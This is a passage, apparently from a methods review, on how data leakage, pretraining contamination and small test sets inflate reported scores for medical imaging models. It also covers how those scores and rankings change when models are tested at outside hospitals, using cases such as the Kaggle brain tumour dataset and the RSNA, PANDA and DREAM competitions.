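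When researchers reuse an open benchmark for years, the field as a whole is choosing the best of many models, even if each team scores its model only once. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this an implicit multiple comparison problem. The effect has been small for the best-known photograph benchmarks. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, scores dropped, but the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Those benchmarks have test sets of 50,000 and 10,000 images, while the median segmentation paper at MICCAI 2023 tested on 62 cases. If scores have a standard deviation of 11 Dice points across cases and a correlation of 0.67 between models, the best of 100 equally good methods on 62 cases would score about 2 points above its true value, which is twice the median lead those papers reported over the second-best method.

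## Checking for leakage between training and test data

Even when a team chooses its model on separate tuning data and scores it only once on the test set, data leakage can make the reported score too high. Leakage is easiest to detect when it comes from duplicate images. It is harder to detect when it comes from other images of the same patients, from the way the team prepared its data or from the source of the images, and hardest when the test images were in a large model's undocumented pretraining data.

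The Brain Tumor MRI Dataset on Kaggle, a popular open benchmark, has several of these problems. Its current version has 7,200 MRI slices in four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The curator merged three earlier collections and supplied a fixed split of 5,600 training and 1,600 test images.

### Duplicate images

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) compared each test image in the Kaggle dataset with every training image and found that 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training set. In SARTAJ, one of the three collections behind the Kaggle dataset, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte copies of a training image. The Kaggle dataset also contains 82.9% of SARTAJ's images, so a researcher who trains on it and presents SARTAJ as external data is mostly scoring the model on its own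 training images.

The true number of copies is much higher. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, also searched for mirrored and rotated copies, and found that 1,269 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set. The curator had announced this version, released in February 2026, as free of duplicates. Many slices had entered the dataset more than once, typically as a mirrored greyscale file and an unmirrored colour file.

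### Other images of the same patient

Neighbouring slices of one brain look much alike without being copies, so a search for duplicates can miss them. Most of the tumour images in the Kaggle dataset come from a figshare collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. With about 13 slices per patient, a random split of the slices puts nearly every patient in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 test images to this collection, and 192 of them (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training set. By allowing for mirrored images, Duong and colleagues traced 917, of which 915 came from such patients. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had neither a detected copy nor a known patient in the training set.

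To measure how much this kind of leakage can inflate a score, two groups each split their data both ways. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, took eight slices from each person's scan and trained three networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained a small network on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to produce cross-sections of tissue. The brain MRI figures below are averages over the three networks.

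| Data | Accuracy, split by patient | Accuracy, split by image |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, brain MRI, 200 people (OASIS) | 67% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's, brain MRI, 34 people (OASIS) | 55% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's, brain MRI, 200 people (ADNI) | 68% | 96% |
| Parkinson's, brain MRI, 200 people | 48% | 95% |
| Parkinson's, brain MRI, 34 people | 49% | 95% |
| Random labels, brain MRI, 200 people | 51% | 95% |
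| Retinal disease, OCT (Srinivasan) | 60% | 90% |
| Retinal disease, OCT (Kermany, version 2) | 67% | 77% |
| Breast cancer, OCT | 94% | 98% |

If a random split holds out a fifth of the slices, each test slice has, on average, 5.6 of the same person's other seven slices in the training set. A network can then score well by recognising the person and returning that person's label. The clearest evidence is the row with random labels, for which Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis. The labels were unrelated to disease, but the networks still reached 95% when the slices were split at random.

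The networks in that study overfitted heavily, and better training might have raised the scores under the patient split and narrowed the gap. But the experiment explains at least one published result. An earlier paper reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS, and its code split the data by slice. Similar networks reached only 66% when Yagis and colleagues split the data by patient.

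Leakage can also come from the split supplied with a dataset. In version 2 of the Kermany retinal dataset, 92% of the test images came from patients who also had images in the training set. Tampu and colleagues' network scored 91% on that split and 67% when the data were split by patient. In version 3, no patient appears in both sets.

Papers often give too little detail to rule out leakage. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans, and that few of those using them with neural networks reported splitting the data by patient. In another review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025), only 2 of 44 studies met all three of the reviewers' criteria for credible results.

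### Preparing the data before splitting it

Any step that uses the whole dataset before the split can carry information from the test cases into the model. The most damaging such step is choosing features by how well they predict the label. Suppose a study has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no features that are pure noise. Each feature matches the diagnosis in 25 patients on average, but the best of the 10,000 will match in about 38, or 76%. If the researcher finds that feature using all 50 patients and then sets ten aside as a test set, it will match the diagnosis in about 76% of those ten. If the researcher sets the ten aside first, the chosen feature will match in about half of them. Yagis and colleagues list several published studies that appear to have selected features on the full dataset, including one on autism that reported 100% accuracy with 280 people.

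Augmentation, making extra images by rotating or otherwise altering existing ones, can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets if it is done before the split. The Kaggle dataset has 203 meningioma images whose file names mark them as augmented. Of the 103 in the test set, 101 are linked to a training image.

Tampu and colleagues warn against normalising images with a mean and variance computed on the full dataset. This is also leakage, but it usually does less harm than selecting features on the full dataset, because it doesn't use the labels and adding a few hundred images to thousands barely changes the mean.

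Sometimes a model's input contains part of the answer. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation models that receive a short caption with each image. For colonoscopy images, a program had chosen the caption's size word using the same reference outline that later served to score the model. "Small" meant that the polyp covered less than 8% of the image. For chest X-rays, annotators had written which zones of the lung were affected. Keeping only the size word or the lung-zone phrase preserved 84 to 98% of the improvement from the full caption. On colonoscopy, the best method they tested without this information had a Dice score of 74.59, compared with 77.23 for the published model that reads the captions. In a clinic nobody has the outline in advance, so a gain that depends on such captions would disappear.

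### A data source that predicts the label

In a merged dataset, an image's source can reveal its label. The no-tumour images in the Kaggle dataset come almost entirely from different sources than the tumour images. Vangala and colleagues tested how much this matters with a header-only baseline, a simple classifier that uses only the image's dimensions, file size, colour mode and compression settings. On the official test set, it separated tumour from no-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where guessing gives 0.5. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the images themselves, reached 0.967, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989.

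The networks receive only pixels resized to a common format, so they have no access to the file headers. But an image's source also affects its pixels, for example through blur from resizing, typical brightness and framing. The header-only result therefore measures how much information the source gives about the label, but not how much of that information the networks use.

Another experiment suggests that tumour classifiers rely heavily on information other than what the tumour looks like. Duong and colleagues trained classifiers on unaltered images, then tested them on images with the tumour painted over in the typical brightness of the rest of the head. On average, the classifiers labelled at most 2.2% of these images as "no tumour", about the same as before the tumours were painted over. The painted area still showed the tumour's position and outline, so some evidence of it remained,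 but the classifiers can hardly have relied on what the tumour itself looked like.

An image's size, shape and colour mode can also reveal its label. Strictly speaking, this is a shortcut and not leakage, like the hospital and scanner shortcuts that can make scores drop on outside data. It belongs in the same audit because neither removing duplicates nor splitting by patient gets rid of it. When Duong and colleagues kept each patient's images, and all copies of an image, on the same side of the split, a classifier given only these three properties still detected tumours with 93% accuracy, compared with about 75% for answering "tumour" every time.

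### Test images in the pretraining data of a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model that its developers pretrain on broad data so that others can apply it to many tasks. Even if users split their own data correctly, their test set may contain images that the developers used for pretraining.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) audited four models that link images with text, using 12,200 chest X-rays from four open datasets. They scored each X-ray for tuberculosis by comparing it with written descriptions of a chest with and without the disease. The developers of CheXficient, one of the four models, list the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR among its pretraining data. On that dataset's 3,000 test images, CheXficient had an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.829 for MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google.

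CheXficient's lead on VinDr-CXR might come from a better model or from its earlier exposure to that dataset. CheXficient also led on a dataset from Shenzhen, by 0.950 to 0.907, while the two models scored nearly the same on the other two datasets. Akhtar and colleagues don't claim that the 3,000 test images were in the pretraining data. They treat the VinDr-CXR result as a test within a familiar dataset rather than external validation.

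CheXficient is unlikely to have memorised the diagnoses. Its AUC for detecting tuberculosis was 0.945 when the comparison group had no abnormal findings, but 0.466 when the group had pneumonia and 0.372 when it had lung tumours. If it had memorised which images showed tuberculosis, it should have done well in all three comparisons. Exposure to the test images during training could still have given it a smaller advantage.

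For the other three models, the question can't be settled either way:

- BioMedCLIP learned from 15 million figures and captions in scientific papers, which may reproduce images from open datasets.
- MedSigLIP's training data include non-public sources.
- OpenCLIP, a general-purpose model, learned from billions of images collected from the web.

All four test datasets are older than the models, so the models could have been trained on the test images. If only the company can search a model's training data, outsiders can't tell whether its score is contaminated. A reported gain of one such model over another could then be too large or too small, depending on which was trained on more of the test images.

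### When leakage raises a score

Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks on the Kaggle dataset and scored them before and after removing the 460 copies from the test set. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average, although they had expected it to fall, and it changed by no more than 0.003 for networks that scored above 0.9. They also tested the networks on outside data, the 559 SARTAJ images with no detected copy in the Kaggle dataset, where balanced accuracy was 0.030 lower on average than on the official test set. They write that three networks did better on the outside images, but their table shows only one, ResNet-18, which rose from 0.862 to 0.924.

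A dataset can have leakage and still give stable scores like these. Suppose a share L of the test cases leaked, and the model gets a share m of them right but would have got a share u right without the leak. The score is then too high by L × (m − u). This inflation is large only if many test cases leaked and the model would otherwise have got many of them wrong. In the Alzheimer's experiments, nearly every test slice had leaked and accuracy without leakage was 67%, so leakage could raise the score a lot. The best network on the Kaggle dataset scored 0.950. Even if it had got all 460 copies right, its accuracy on the other 1,140 images would be about 0.930, so removing the copies could lower its score by at most about 0.02.

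Deleting the leaked images also doesn't reveal u, because the remaining images may be easier or harder than the full test set. The score of the weakest of the nine networks rose from 0.589 to 0.622 after the deletion, which suggests that the leaked images were harder than the rest.

Most of the leak also remained. Duong and colleagues counted 1,269 copies, so at least 809 of the 1,140 supposedly clean images, or 71%, had a copy in the training set. Many of the copies were mirrored, but Vangala and colleagues had randomly mirrored the training images, so a mirrored copy was as useful to the networks as an exact one. The same team also found that the networks drew on similar parts of leaked and clean images, and concluded that memorisation didn't drive the results. That comparison has the same weakness, because most of the supposedly clean images had leaked.

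The outside corpus, SARTAJ, had also supplied part of the training data, and the search for overlap missed mirrored copies. Duong and colleagues ran a stricter test by training classifiers only on figshare tumour images and testing them on SARTAJ tumour images with no link to figshare. Accuracy was 36 to 39%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three tumour types. Some of SARTAJ's glioma labels may be wrong, which could partly explain the low accuracy.

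The most informative check is to split the same images differently and retrain. Duong and colleagues first kept only ordinary copies on the same side of the split, then did the same for mirrored copies, rotated copies and images of the same patient as well. The second split lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 3.6 points for large pretrained networks that they fine-tuned, and by 3.3 to 7.8 points for simpler classifiers built on fixed image features. Accuracy dropped on test images that had a copy or the same patient in the training data under the first split, while the average change for other images was close to zero. In an earlier version of their paper, they compared leaked with clean test images, as Vangala and colleagues did, and estimated that leakage inflated accuracy by less than half a point. They now say that this estimate was wrong. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded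 Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) reports a similar drop on the same dataset, from 98.9% with a random split to about 96% after grouping near-duplicates.

Leakage can distort a reported gain even when both models had the same training and test data, because one of them may benefit more. Duong and colleagues tested whether a simulated quantum circuit improved a classifier. The classifier with the circuit was less accurate than an ordinary one of similar size, by 4.4 points with the leakier split and 6.0 points with the stricter one. Leakage hid 1.6 points of the difference, which is more than the entire gain many papers report.

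### How to audit a dataset

An audit needs the images and, if possible, the original collections they came from. Most of it runs on an ordinary computer.

1. **Trace the sources.** Record the version of the dataset and every collection that went into it. Two datasets with a common source are not independent until a search for overlap shows otherwise.
2. **Search for exact copies by comparing pixels.** Saving an image again changes the file but may leave the picture as it was. Vangala and colleagues found no identical files across the Kaggle dataset's split, while Duong and colleagues found 114 test images whose pixels matched a training image exactly.
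3. **Search for near-copies by correlation.** Shrink each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, subtract its mean and scale it so that the squares of the pixel values add up to 1. Then multiply two images pixel by pixel and add up the products. The sum is 1 if the images differ only in overall brightness and contrast. Compare every test image with every training image in all eight combinations of rotation and mirroring. Vangala and colleagues counted a correlation of 0.98 or more as a copy. Raising the cut-off to 0.995 only reduced the count from 460 to 432, which suggests that the matches were real, but a stable count can't show how many copies the search missed.
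4. **Look at pairs on both sides of the cut-off.** Duong and colleagues inspected 130 accepted pairs, and all showed the same image or the same examination. Most of the 40 rejected pairs they inspected did too, so their search still missed some.
5. **Run the search on a clean control dataset.** Many people look for duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that summarises the pattern of light and dark in an image. When Vangala and colleagues tried a common one on chest X-rays in which they had found no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images, because all chest X-rays have much the same layout. A hash can still serve as a first filter if correlation confirms each match. A control only reveals false alarms, so it is worth planting some mirrored and recompressed copies as well, to see whether the search finds them.
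6. **Recover patient identifiers.** If the dataset has none, match its images to the original collections and take the identifiers from there. Report how many images this worked for: the 95.5% that Vangala and colleagues found applies to only 12.6% of the test set. They also warn that the figshare files store each image with rows and columns swapped. A program that ignores this finds no matches at all, which looks like proof that no patients overlap.
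7. **Train a header-only baseline.** Fit it on the official training set and score it on the official test set. On the chest X-rays, it scored 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set but 0.496 on the test set, so the clue in the training files was useless for the test. A score near chance doesn't rule out clues in the pixels. A tiny thumbnail is a useful second baseline: with only 8 × 8 pixels per image, Duong and colleagues' classifier chose the right one of four classes 78.9% of the time.
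8. **Split again and retrain.** Keep all copies and all images of a patient on the same side, retrain both models and compare them again. If the gain shrinks by more than chance and retraining can explain, leakage probably contributed to it.

Random labels can show how much a particular network gains from having the same patients in the training and test data, provided that each patient has the same random label in both. Tampu and colleagues instead trained on random labels and scored against the real ones. A network that had memorised every test image would be expected to score at chance with this method, so a result near chance doesn't rule out leakage.

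## Testing the model on data from other hospitals

Even after leaks are removed from a dataset, a new model may beat an older one only at the hospitals that supplied the scans, if both models were trained and tested on scans from those same hospitals. Testing both models on scans from other hospitals can show whether the new model's score falls and whether it still beats the older model. Only the comparison with the older model directly tests the reported gain, but most of the published evidence is about how far scores fall.

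### How far scores usually fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that had both internal and external test results, 70 of which did worse on external data. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, AUC fell by at least 0.10 for 21 algorithms and by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 21. It changed by less than 0.05 for 40 and rose by 0.05 or more for 4.

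Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Only 77 of them tested a model at another institution and gave scores that could be compared directly. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% rise to a 44% fall. A minority of large falls raised this average. The fall was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 studies, and those 60 must have averaged less than 5% for the overall average to be 6%. The review also combines different measures, including Dice scores, AUC and accuracy, so the 6% average is not a reliable estimate of how far a particular model's AUC will fall.

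Publication bias probably makes the average fall in accuracy look too small, because researchers whose model fails at a second hospital may never publish the result. Kelly and colleagues suspect this because so many of the published models did well both at their original hospital and elsewhere. If tuning or leakage inflated the internal score, however, the fall looks too large, because part of it is only the removal of that inflation.

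Scores vary more by chance when external test sets are small. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.90 at two hospitals, and each test set has 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.032 for each score and 0.045 for the difference. About one such model in seven would appear to lose 0.05 or more at the second hospital, and as many would appear to gain that much. The external sets in the first review were significantly smaller than the development sets, so chance could explain some of the moderate falls, but few of those above 0.10. Small sets also make publication bias worse because they produce more lucky results to choose from. The reviewers advise caution about models that score higher externally, because the external data may be unrepresentative or have leaked into training.

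A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), includes too few studies to show whether the problem has shrunk. It found six eligible studies of CT or MRI models from 2022 to mid-2025, and reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 and falls in specificity of up to 24 percentage points. Only four of the six studies gave an AUC for both datasets, and only four gave a specificity for both. Of the four that gave both specificities, two showed a rise, one showed a fall of one point, and one, a study of 100 patients, showed a fall of 24 points.

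Individual results from 2025 and 2026 still vary widely:

- In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), models trained on more than 150,000 chest X-rays from one collection lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUC on two others.
- Ishikawa (2026), in *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs*, trained a model on 48 videos from a single site to recognise whether the lung slides normally against the chest wall. Its AUC was 0.96 in cross-validation on those videos and 0.71 on 213 clips from online videos. Using only clips from the same type of probe raised the external figure to just 0.72.
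- Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The two starting values differ because each comparison uses only the findings that both sites had labelled.

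The rise in Hanoi may partly reflect better labels. Panels of radiologists labelled the Hanoi X-rays, whereas the NIH labels came from automated searches of written reports. But panels also labelled the Stanford X-rays, where the score fell.

### The neck fracture models at a trauma centre

In 2022, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a contest on detecting fractures of the cervical spine (the neck). Contestants had 2,019 CT scans for training, and the public and private test sets had 304 and 789 scans. In *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, Hu, Patel and Ball (2024) tested seven of the eight prize-winning models on 1,829 scan series from a trauma centre in Toronto. These covered every adult who had an emergency neck CT there after an injury in 2022. The researchers left out the second-placed model because its published code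 didn't reproduce its competition score.

The competition used only scans without contrast agent, a dye that makes blood vessels stand out, but the hospital's scans included both kinds. These are the averages over the seven models:

| | Private test set | Hospital, no contrast | Hospital, with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 789 | 1,308 | 521 |
| Scans with a fracture | 362 (46%) | 55 (4%) | 75 (14%) |
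| AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.8% | 73.5% |
| Flagged scans that had a fracture | 93.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% |

On the scans without contrast, the models missed a third of the fractures, compared with an eighth in the competition, yet their accuracy rose slightly. Fractures were so rare at the hospital that a program that labeled every scan fracture-free would have been 96% accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would have hidden the fall in sensitivity. With 55 fractures, the 95% margin for a sensitivity of 67% is about 12 points either way. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 20-point fall, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger.

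The fall in sensitivity also depends on the cut-offs. For each model, the researchers chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the public test set, and kept it for the hospital scans. One model flagged 448 of the 521 scans with contrast, finding all 75 fractures but with a specificity of only 16%. Its AUC on those scans was 0.87, so a higher cut-off would have cleared many more of the healthy patients but missed some fractures. Chapagai and colleagues saw the opposite error at Stanford. With the cut-off from the training hospital, their network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, though its AUC for that finding stayed above 0.82. Results at the old cut-off show how a model would perform if a hospital installed it unchanged, while AUC measures how well it can still separate sick from healthy patients.

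The Toronto scans were not fully external, because the hospital had contributed scans of other patients to the competition. Some of the models' training data may have come from the same scanners, and the fall in performance could be larger at a hospital that contributed no scans. The competition data were easier in some ways, because the organisers had removed scans with motion artefacts, earlier surgery or incomplete coverage of the neck.

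The 100-patient study in the newer review tested a model from an RSNA neck fracture challenge on older patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. In Toronto, sensitivity fell instead, on scans without contrast. So even for one task, a reader can't predict from the competition result whether missed fractures or false alarms will increase.

### Two competitions with outside test sets

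Some organisers plan the external test as part of the competition. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports on PANDA, a 2020 Kaggle competition on grading prostate biopsies. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2016–17 competition on finding breast cancer, run by the DREAM initiative, which organises biomedical contests.

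PANDA used quadratically weighted kappa, which measures how closely the model's grades agree with those of experts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Stage | PANDA | DREAM mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10,616 biopsies | about 72,000 examinations |
| Public test set | 393 biopsies | about 29,000 examinations |
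| Private test set | 545 biopsies: kappa 0.931 | 43,257 examinations: AUC 0.858 |
| External test set | US, 741 biopsies: kappa 0.862 | Sweden, 166,578 examinations: AUC 0.903 |
| Second external test set | Sweden, 330 biopsies: kappa 0.868 | |

The PANDA scores are averages over 15 algorithms, and the DREAM scores belong to the best single model.

During the PANDA competition, 1,010 teams submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms. The organisers later selected 15 teams and reran their algorithms on the external sets, which the teams never saw. An algorithm with typical accuracy detected 98.6% of the cancers in the US set and 97.7% in the Swedish set, compared with 99.7% in the private test set. But its specificity fell from 92.9% in the private test set to 75.2% in the US set and 84.3% in the Swedish set, so it misclassified healthy tissue as cancerous much more often. Bulten and colleagues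 think this happened partly because the teams could choose their cut-offs only on the public test set.

Despite the lower kappa, the algorithms did about as well as doctors on 237 of the US cases. They averaged 0.828, and 20 US pathologists averaged 0.820. Although the Swedish external set came from a different laboratory and scanner, the one expert who graded it had also graded the Swedish biopsies in the training data, so the algorithms may have learned that person's habits. A panel of six other experts graded the US set.

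The DREAM organisers kept the mammograms behind a firewall. Teams sent in their code and could have at most nine submissions scored on the public test set, which limited tuning. The private test set came from the same US health system as the training data and included 283 women with cancer, while the Swedish test set included 780. The best model did better on the Swedish set than on the US one. Schaffter and colleagues suggest that cancers were easier to detect in Sweden because women there went longer between screenings.

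A model that does well at one outside hospital may do worse at the next. After the contest, the organisers combined the leading models into an ensemble, which merges their predictions into one score. Its AUC was 0.895 on the private test set and 0.923 on the data from Sweden. In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) then tested the ensemble on 37,317 examinations from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where its AUC was 0.852. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, programs for segmenting brain tumours did well on average across 32 institutions but failed on particular data.

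### Whether the ranking holds

As with public and private scores, a drop that all models share leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking was nearly unchanged in DREAM, where Schaffter and colleagues ran the top 20 models on the Swedish data and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the US and Swedish AUCs.

The seven neck fracture models kept their order much less well:

| Final place | Private test set, AUC | Hospital, no contrast | Hospital, with contrast |
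|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation between final place and hospital AUC is about 0.1 for scans without contrast and 0.7 for scans with it. With only 55 fractures, each AUC for scans without contrast has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the order of the models between 0.87 and 0.92 could be due to chance. The fifth-placed model's drop is almost certainly real. Its 95% interval on scans without contrast runs from 0.72 to 0.86, below those of the two best models, and it also did worst on scans with contrast. Three models with the same private AUC did far better on the hospital scans.

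The two competitions differ partly because the DREAM models were much further apart to begin with. Half of the 31 DREAM finalists had an AUC of 0.611 or less, and the best had about 0.86, so the top 20 spanned more than 0.2. The private AUCs of the neck fracture models were all within 0.02 of each other.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's score at a hospital is its general quality plus an amount specific to that hospital and its test cases. If general quality has a standard deviation of σ across models, and the specific part has a standard deviation of τ at each hospital, the correlation between the models' scores at two hospitals is

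σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With local variation of τ = 0.015, the correlation is 0.98 if the spread between models, σ, is 0.10, and 0.31 if σ is 0.01. The same local variation that barely changes the ranking of models that differ widely in performance can thoroughly reorder models that perform similarly. DREAM's 0.98 is therefore good evidence that a strong model will beat a weak one in another country, but it is little help in predicting whether a one-point lead will hold there.

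A competition on rheumatoid arthritis falls between these two. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models* (Sun, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a DREAM contest that ended in 2020, in which models scored joint damage on X-rays of hands and feet. After it closed, the organisers ran the models on 50 sets of X-rays from another clinical trial. They used the concordance index to measure how well the ranking held. This index is the share of pairs of models that come in the same order on both datasets, and a random order gives 0.5.

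| Task | Concordance | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Overall damage | 0.71 | 29% |
| Narrowing of the joint space | 0.78 | 22% |
| Bone erosion | 0.82 | 18% |

For comparison, a rank correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a concordance of about 0.94 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. In two of the three tasks, a team that hadn't been among the leaders did better than the others on the new X-rays. The new images were of poorer quality, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some programs may handle differences in quality better than others. With only 50 sets, chance must also account for some of the changes.

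PANDA gives less information about rankings. Many teams with high scores on the public test set kept them on the private one, but the main external results are averages over the 15 algorithms. All 15 teams had finished in the top 30 of about a thousand, so small differences between them would be hard to confirm on 330 or 741 biopsies.

Rankings seem to carry over better between similar datasets. *CRS-Bench* (2026) compares programs that turn medical images into features for other models. The rank correlation between the programs' AUCs on two US chest X-ray collections was 0.864. The benchmark also calculates a composite score from AUC and measures of reliability. When its developers left out one dataset and used the composite score from the others to predict the ranking on it, the correlations were 0.55 for skin images, 0.71 for retinal photographs and 0.27 for chest X-rays. The composite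 score never identified the top-ranked program on the dataset left out. These correlations are lower partly because the composite score measures more than AUC.

### Whether the gain holds

Suppose a new model scores 0.92 on data from the hospital where it was trained and 0.85 on data from another hospital. If an older model's score falls from 0.90 to 0.82, the new model's lead has grown from 0.02 to 0.03. If the older model's score falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, the new model is now worse. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper tests only the new model on outside data, however many hospitals it includes.

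Four comparisons that include both sides show how differently a gain can behave:

| Comparison | Gain at home | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM ensemble over the best single model, AUC | 0.037 | 0.020 in Sweden, 0.024 at UCLA |
| Radiologist plus ensemble over radiologist alone, specificity | 1.5 points | 1.8 points in Sweden, −0.5 at UCLA |
| DenseNet-121 over a vision transformer on chest X-rays, AUC | 0.013 and 0.012 | 0.021 at Stanford, 0.007 in Hanoi |
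| ResNet-50 over Mammo-CLIP on mammograms, AUC | 0.020 | −0.049 in China, −0.087 in India |

The ensemble still beat each of its 11 component models on the UCLA data, where those models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.83. Its own AUC was at least 0.04 lower than in either earlier test. The teams had refined their models after the contest, so the ensemble was compared with slightly stronger models at UCLA than in the first two tests.

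**The advantage over a radiologist disappeared at UCLA, although the AUC barely changed.** When the organisers added the radiologist's reading to the ensemble, the AUC was 0.94 on the private test set and in Sweden, and 0.935 at UCLA. This combined method was meant to reduce false alarms without missing more cancers. At about the same sensitivity as the radiologist, it had a higher specificity in the first two tests but not at UCLA (92.5% against 93.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The advantage also depended on whether the method was compared with one radiologist or two. In Sweden, where two radiologists read each mammogram, it had no significant advantage over their joint decision.

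For women at UCLA who had already had breast cancer, the combined method was worse than the radiologist alone. It found 60% of cancers, compared with 85% for the radiologist, and its specificity was also lower.

**A small lead persisted on outside data.** Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks in the chest X-ray comparison on the same NIH data. DenseNet-121 stayed ahead at Stanford, where both scores fell, and in Hanoi, where both rose. The confidence intervals overlap at both places, so confirming either lead would require a paired comparison. The pattern was similar in the DINOv3 study, which used far more test images. Networks that started from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, did best on the home data at the higher image resolution and remained best on both outside collections.

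**A statistically significant lead can reverse on outside data.** In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five types of network on scanned film mammograms from the US. They tested the networks on 714 held-out images from the same collection and on sets from China (1,032 images), India (509) and the UK (322). ResNet-50, pretrained on everyday photographs, scored highest on the US test images, with an AUC of 0.867. Mammo-CLIP, pretrained on mammograms and their reports, scored 0.847, and the difference was statistically significant. On the Chinese and Indian sets, Mammo-CLIP had a statistically significant lead over ResNet-50. The two did not differ significantly on the smaller UK set.

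These networks lost between 0.165 and 0.320 of AUC on the external images, and the best external score was 0.681, so no clinic should use any of them unchanged. The reversal in ranking still matters when choosing a network to develop further. Gabbualoy and colleagues used the same data split, training budget and three random seeds for all five networks, and the reversals remained significant when they ran the test separately for each seed and combined the results. The comparison on the home images was fair and correctly identified the best network for those images, but that network wasn't the best on images from the other two countries.

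The measure can also affect whether a gain seems to hold. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several networks on each of four collections and tested them on the others. No network was best everywhere, and scores on the other collections fell further and more often for measures that focus on the positive cases than for AUC. A new model could therefore keep its lead in AUC but lose it in the measure a hospital cares about.

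### When an external test finds no gain

A non-significant result on a small external set doesn't show that the gain has disappeared. The example in the discussion of paired comparisons had a one-point gain on 4,000 scans, with a standard error of 0.45 points. If the same two models tie on 500 scans from another hospital, again disagreeing on 8% of them, the standard error is 1.26 points. The 95% interval for the external gain then runs from about −2.5 to +2.5 points, and the original one-point gain is well inside it.

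Claiming that the gain shrank requires comparing the two gains. The standard error of their difference is √(0.45² + 1.26²), or 1.34 points, so a fall of one point is only 0.7 standard errors. The external test provides almost no evidence either way, and the gain is best treated as unconfirmed outside the first hospital.

Winning at three outside hospitals is also weak evidence that a new model is better, because it would happen one time in eight if the two models were equally good. The size of each gain and its confidence interval are more informative than the number of wins. Scans from several hospitals are still more useful than the same number from one, because they show how much the gain varies between hospitals.

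## Finding out why the score dropped

When a model scores lower at a new hospital, the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can correct a badly placed cut-off in an afternoon, but a model that has learned to recognise hospitals may need new training data. The cause also matters for judging a reported gain, because some causes lower the scores of both models being compared by the same amount, while others affect only one.

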